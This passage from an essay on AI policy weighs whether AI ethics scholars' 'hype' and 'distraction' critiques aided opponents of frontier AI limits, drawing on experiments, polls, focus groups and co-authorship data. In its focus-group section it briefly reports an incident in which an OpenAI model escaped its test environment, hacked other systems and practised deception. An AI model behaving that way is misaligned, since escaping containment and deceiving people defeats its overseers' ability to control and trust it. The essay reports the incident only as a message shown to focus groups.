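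Karpf's advice about the near future comes closer to theirs, however. He thinks sensible regulation will never come from the Trump administration and asks which member of it anyone would trust with the job. A reader who agreed might not bother supporting a federal law on frontier AI before 2029. That would be a mild way of withholding support, but it would result largely from Karpf's distrust of the government rather than his doubts about extinction. His claim that rationalists do not want governments to regulate AI is less convincing. The Center for AI Safety, for example, had backed SB 1047, which would have placed binding duties on developers.

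There is no sign that opponents of frontier limits used the three essays. They had little need to, since the president was already calling the danger a hoax.

### Attacks on the ethics agenda

The politicians and investors who fought frontier limits were often more hostile to the critics' agenda than to work on catastrophic risk. In Paris, Vance promised that American AI would be free from ideological bias and mocked an image generator for drawing George Washington as Black. On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology and criticizes concepts including unconscious bias, systemic racism and intersectionality. The best-known study by Joy Buolamwini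 and Gebru has "intersectional" in its title and found that commercial software misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men.

The White House's AI Action Plan, published the same day, recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's main guidance on managing AI risk. It also recommended that the government test frontier models for national security risks, including help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. If AI ethics critics had shaped the administration's thinking, the plan would likely have done roughly the opposite. The president's December 2025 order against state AI laws singled out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which it said might force models to produce false results.

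This hostility did not prevent opponents from using the critics' arguments. People often quote an adversary who agrees with them on one point, as Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors did at length. But the hostility helps explain where the critics' names appeared. Citing Bender is useful only with an audience that respects her. It could help two House Democrats writing to the Democratic speaker of California's Assembly, or a think tank that wanted readers to see doubts about extinction as mainstream. It was no use to Vance or Sacks, whose supporters regarded research on bias as part of the problem.

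## What experiments, surveys and citation data show

Letters and speeches can show who cited whom, but an experiment is the best way to find out whether an argument changes people's minds. Researchers have tested the critics' claim that talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms. Nobody appears to have published the reverse test, in which people read that such talk is hype and then say whether they support limits on frontier AI.

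### Headlines about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran between February and June 2024. The 10,800 participants were American, except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. One group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, that presented AI as an existential threat. A second group read about immediate risks, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the quality of the writing would not vary between groups.

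Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the average ratings. An asterisk marks effects that stayed statistically significant after a correction for testing 69 hypotheses.

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
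|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | not measured | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | not measured | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm and, in most comparisons, slightly more worried about immediate harm too. In every group, people thought immediate harm from AI was more likely than existential harm.

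The drop of 0.42 in the second experiment is the only result that favours the distraction claim, and it only just missed significance after the correction (*P* = 0.051). The third experiment was larger, and its participants rated every statement instead of one chosen at random, so its estimate of +0.11 deserves more weight. Its published *P* value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is consistent with a tiny distraction effect but not a large one. However, half the participants in the second experiment were British and none in the third were, so British readers may react differently.

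The experiments measured what people thought just after reading five headlines, while the critics were mostly complaining about how regulators, funders and newspapers divide their attention over months or years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI systems as people, likewise concludes that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding and regulatory attention. Hoes also qualified her claim, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

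The result also leaves open whether the critics' attacks on existential-risk framing set back frontier limits. A headline about extinction only competes with present harms for attention, whereas calling a warning hype attacks its credibility. Hoes and Gilardi's second group, which read only about immediate risks, comes closest to testing the critics' effect, but its headlines highlighted present dangers without accusing anyone of inventing future ones. The researchers also asked about support for AI policies and for a petition on responsible AI development, but they don't report the answers in the main article.

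Arvind Narayanan responded to the study online, writing that he had been wrong about the distraction argument, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought distraction had occurred neither in individual opinion nor among the coalitions that influence policy. He also thought the safety and ethics camps had often benefited from each other since 2023, though they were generally unwilling to work together. This is a notable concession because Narayanan had attacked the pause letter, but it too is about whether existential-risk framing hurt the ethics camp, not the reverse.

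### Searches, followers and grants

An analysis posted online in late 2023, which Swoboda and colleagues cite against the distraction claim, looked outside the laboratory for evidence that that year's spring warnings about existential risk had drawn attention away from present harms. If they had, the loss should have appeared in policy, Google searches, the number of people following AI ethics advocates on Twitter, or grants.

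Most of the evidence pointed the other way. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and Joy Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Bender, Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, another well-known critic of the industry, gained followers faster during or soon after the wave of warnings. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million for three years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.1 million for two, which raised its yearly funding from about $330,000 to $550,000. Britain's summit was an exception, because three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk.

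The search data are harder to interpret. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for Bender rose by 0.4 and searches for copyright fell by 0.3. The analysis treats copyright as the only topic that could have lost attention, but its figures also show a small fall for "AI ethics", with a confidence interval that excludes zero. These estimates are causal only if nothing else affected both kinds of search, which is hard to believe in a year when news about AI came out almost daily. People also look up copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI.

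Grants take months to arrange, so some of the money may reflect decisions funders made before the warnings. The analysis is good evidence that support for work on present harms did not collapse, but weak evidence about subtler effects. Its author, who works on AI governance and is closer to the existential-risk camp, came to think the question was unimportant. People who agreed on the size of the risks would have little reason to argue about distraction, and those who disagree will probably never settle it.

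The search data suggest that the warnings made some critics better known. Journalists covering the extinction statement needed someone who disagreed with it, and Bender was an obvious person to call. That gave her criticism a larger audience, but the search data don't show how that audience reacted. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70% of American voters polled in July 2023, after two months of such coverage, still agreed with the statement. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed a year later. Students may have heard more of the critics' arguments, but they differ from other voters in too many ways for the comparison to show much.

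### Do sceptical arguments reduce support for rules?

*Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of 1,202 adults by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, comes closest to testing the sceptics' arguments. The researchers told all participants that some experts feared AI programs could become uncontrollable, and that others considered such concerns "exaggerated and an overreaction". Participants then read arguments for and against most of the proposals before judging them.

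One proposal would require developers to pass a test before anyone could use their AI programs for important decisions, such as who gets a loan or a job. Participants read an objection, based on work by the Center for Data Innovation, that government should intervene only on "clear evidence that a problem has occurred". Lofgren and Newsom had made similar demands for evidence when they opposed SB 1047. Although 60% of participants found the objection convincing, 79% favoured the proposal. Support for the survey's six proposals ranged from 74% to 80%.

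People can evidently find a sceptical argument convincing without drawing the conclusion its author wants. But the survey cannot show how much the argument reduced support, because every respondent read it. Respondents also read arguments in favour, which they found more convincing. Most of the proposals dealt with present harms, so people who thought extinction risk was hype had no reason to oppose them.

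*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an AI Policy Institute survey of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, did ask about frontier limits. Mandatory safety standards for the most advanced models were preferred by 78%, and no regulation by 8%. The standards explicitly included guardrails against bioweapons and against AI escaping human control. No regulation is a weak alternative, since even many companies ask for something more, but respondents also preferred required government review of models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. Asked to choose between a focus on safety review and a focus on AI opportunity, much the same contrast Vance drew in Paris, 69% chose safety review.

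The institute says it paired most options with their strongest objection, but none of the objections it describes is that the danger is hype, a distraction or a ploy by large companies. The poll therefore shows only that support for frontier limits survives objections other than the ones relevant here.

Focus groups provide a little more evidence. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious played messages about AI to conservative and liberal men and women, who turned dials to record their reactions as they listened. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. Before the second round, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked others and practised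 deception, in an incident involving Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of it. Many were horrified, and risks that had sounded like fearmongering now seemed plausible.

Conservatives' distrust of the executives is consistent with the hype claim having reached them, though they have plenty of other reasons to distrust technology executives. More importantly, participants in the first round supported six policies, including government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that is true of the wider public, persuading people that catastrophe is hype would do little to reduce support for limits on frontier AI. However, these were small discussions without a control group. The firm also tested an optimistic script against regulation, but its weak points were promises of miraculous gains in health, food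 and prosperity, and the critics would have rejected that script too.

Extinction may be a poor argument to campaign on. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. They think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about dangers unlike anything they have experienced. These explanations would hold even without the critics' work. Trippenbach and colleagues take existential risk seriously, and they recommend campaigning on everyday harms to create demand for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks. On that view, the harms the critics emphasise give supporters of frontier limits some of their best arguments.

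Andrew Ng drew a different lesson from a British message test. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, which also supports federal pre-emption, he wrote that the extinction argument had largely failed and that "our community beat it back". A low score cannot show that anyone defeated the message, because the message may never have worked. Ng did not mention AI ethics scholars, and he warned that campaigners would now turn to the environment, jobs and children, which are mostly subjects that those scholars raise.

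It is unclear whether public fear declined. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, while Trippenbach and colleagues describe it as steady at around 60%. Both cite the Seismic Foundation, where two of Trippenbach's team work, so the difference probably comes from the wording of the questions. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, there is no agreed decline to attribute to the critics.

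### Disagreement among experts

Critics could also weaken support for a law by showing the public that experts disagree. This might matter because, as Fisher and Severini (2025) explain in *Making AI Inevitable*, most people understand little about how AI works and rely on cues from prominent figures. Less than two weeks after the extinction statement, UN Secretary-General António Guterres cited the warnings of "scientists and experts" as a reason for global action. Fisher and Severini object that he presented a divided field as united. That kind of appeal is harder to make when a well-known figure publicly disagrees.

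AI researchers do disagree about existential risk. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers, which suggests that most are not concerned. In the survey that Scott Alexander cites, over half put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 10% or more. Both results can be accurate, because a researcher may give a disaster a 10% chance and still not describe herself as concerned.

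No published experiment appears to have tested whether telling people that experts disagree about AI catastrophe changes their support for regulation. Believing that experts disagree could plausibly lower support, but the ethics critics are not the only possible source of that belief. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, may well have done more than any ethics scholar to spread it.

### Wanting both kinds of rule

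The available surveys suggest that people who worry about AI's present harms also tend to worry about losing control of it. The critics' arguments would do most damage if these people instead saw limits on frontier AI as a rival cause. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) estimates how answers to one question predict answers to others, using a survey that also asked about the EU's rules. Respondents who thought current regulation was not strict enough had a 59.8% chance of being strongly concerned that AI might become uncontrollable, against 28.7% for those who thought it appropriate. Among people who strongly agreed that AI spreads misinformation, the chance was 55.8%. Both fears may come from a general distrust of the technology.

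In the Maryland survey, 79% of Americans favoured testing AI programs that make important decisions. In the other poll, 78% preferred mandatory standards for the most advanced models to no regulation. If both figures are right, at least 57% of Americans favour both policies. That minimum is rough, because the polls were ten months apart and worded their questions differently, but the figures would have to be very wrong for the two groups of supporters not to overlap.

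Support of this kind is broad but shallow. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Politicians can safely ignore an opinion that does not affect votes. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that when the public pays little attention to an issue, elites and institutions mostly decide the policy. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 even though Californians favoured it by more than two to one.

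If the critics helped opponents of frontier limits, they therefore probably did so by influencing officials rather than the public. Researchers know much less about officials. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found only one earlier survey of American policymakers' opinions on AI, in which 690 local officials answered questions about technologies such as self-driving cars and autonomous surgery.

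### An experiment that would test the accusation

The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Every participant would read a neutral summary of a bill like SB 1047 and a short warning from scientists that advanced models could help someone build a weapon or could escape human control. The researchers would then assign each person at random to read one of five texts:

1. an article on an unrelated subject;
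2. a critique by two AI ethics scholars, who call the warning hype and a distraction from present harms;
3. the same critique, word for word, but under the name of a technology trade association;
4. the scholars' critique again, followed by the regulation they want;
5. a trade association's usual argument, that the bill would raise costs and drive companies out of the state.

Bender and Hanna's article in Scientific American could supply the critique. In it, they make the distraction claim and cite Microsoft's "Sparks" paper on GPT-4 as an example of industry research based on "junk science". Lofgren and Eshoo later attacked the same paper in a footnote. The researchers would have to tell participants afterwards that they had changed some of the names.

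Participants would finally rate their support for the bill from 0 to 100, and do the same for a bill against discrimination by hiring software. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the critique lowers support for frontier limits. If it lowered support more when attributed to scholars than when the same words were attributed to a trade association, that would be the first direct support for Baum's conjecture about unpaid sceptics. The fourth group would show whether it matters that opponents quote critics without their demands, as Lofgren and Eshoo did with Bender. The fifth would show whether industry gains anything from the critics beyond what its own arguments provide.

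The number of people needed depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), persuasive messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on average on a 100-point scale, but the researchers deliberately chose policies on which people had weak opinions. A critique of a warning would probably do less, so three points is a sensible target. The formula for each group is

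*n* = 2(*z*₁ + *z*₂)²σ² / δ²

where δ is the effect, here 3 points, and σ is the standard deviation of the ratings, for which 25 points is a reasonable guess. The two *z* values set the permitted rates of error. With four planned comparisons and a total false-positive rate of 5%, *z*₁ is 2.50. For a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, *z*₂ is 1.28. That gives 2 × 14.3 × 625 / 9, or about 1,985 people per group and just over 9,900 in total. Allowing for one in ten who fail to finish or pay attention, the researchers should recruit about 11,000, close to the number in Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments.

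Even that sample might be too small to test whether the critique is more persuasive when attributed to scholars. If it lowered support by three points when attributed to scholars and by two when attributed to a trade association, detecting the one-point difference would take nine times as many people per group.

Legislators' staff would be more informative participants than the public, but there are few of them. With 150 in each of two groups, the experiment would reliably detect only differences of about nine points or more. It would also leave out the factors that matter most in a real decision, such as who donated and who contacted the office most recently.

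### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller found that more than 80% of collaborations in AI safety and ethics research stay within one field. If researchers in the two fields rarely meet, they may be more likely to misunderstand each other in public and less likely to support each other's bills. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences and kept those that matched at least one of 216 keywords, such as "reward hacking" for safety or "algorithmic bias" for ethics. They used a language model to discard papers that were about something else, then mapped which of the remaining authors had written together, leaving out anyone with a single paper.

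The best-connected 1% of these authors, about 46 people, lie on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between AI safety and AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller, who do not name these people, conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few brokers. But the figure is still 52.9% when they shuffle the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, so most of the concentration comes from the structure of AI research, in which a few people have very many co-authors.

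Other figures also make the division look less severe. Just over half of the 4,564 authors had work that matched keywords from both fields. Chains of five or fewer co-authorship links connect 16.9% of pairs made up of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, compared with 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers and 15% of pairs of ethics researchers. Ethics researchers are therefore thinly connected to each other as well as to safety researchers.

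The safety keywords include "jailbreaking" and "explainability", so many of the people in that half of the map may not be especially worried about extinction. Roytburg and Miller also studied co-authorship rather than citations, so their map cannot show who reads or is influenced by whom. It covers only conference papers and leaves out a prominent collaboration listed in their own bibliography, the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, which Raji, Kapoor and Narayanan co-authored with Yoshua Bengio.

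Even a complete separation between the two fields would not settle whether the critiques aided opponents of regulation. Unions and AI safety groups supported SB 53 together without having to publish together first. A politician can also use one field's work against the other whether or not the two are in contact. Separation may make this easier, because a scholar with few contacts in the other field is less likely to hear that someone has used her work against a bill that field supports, or to be asked whether she agrees.
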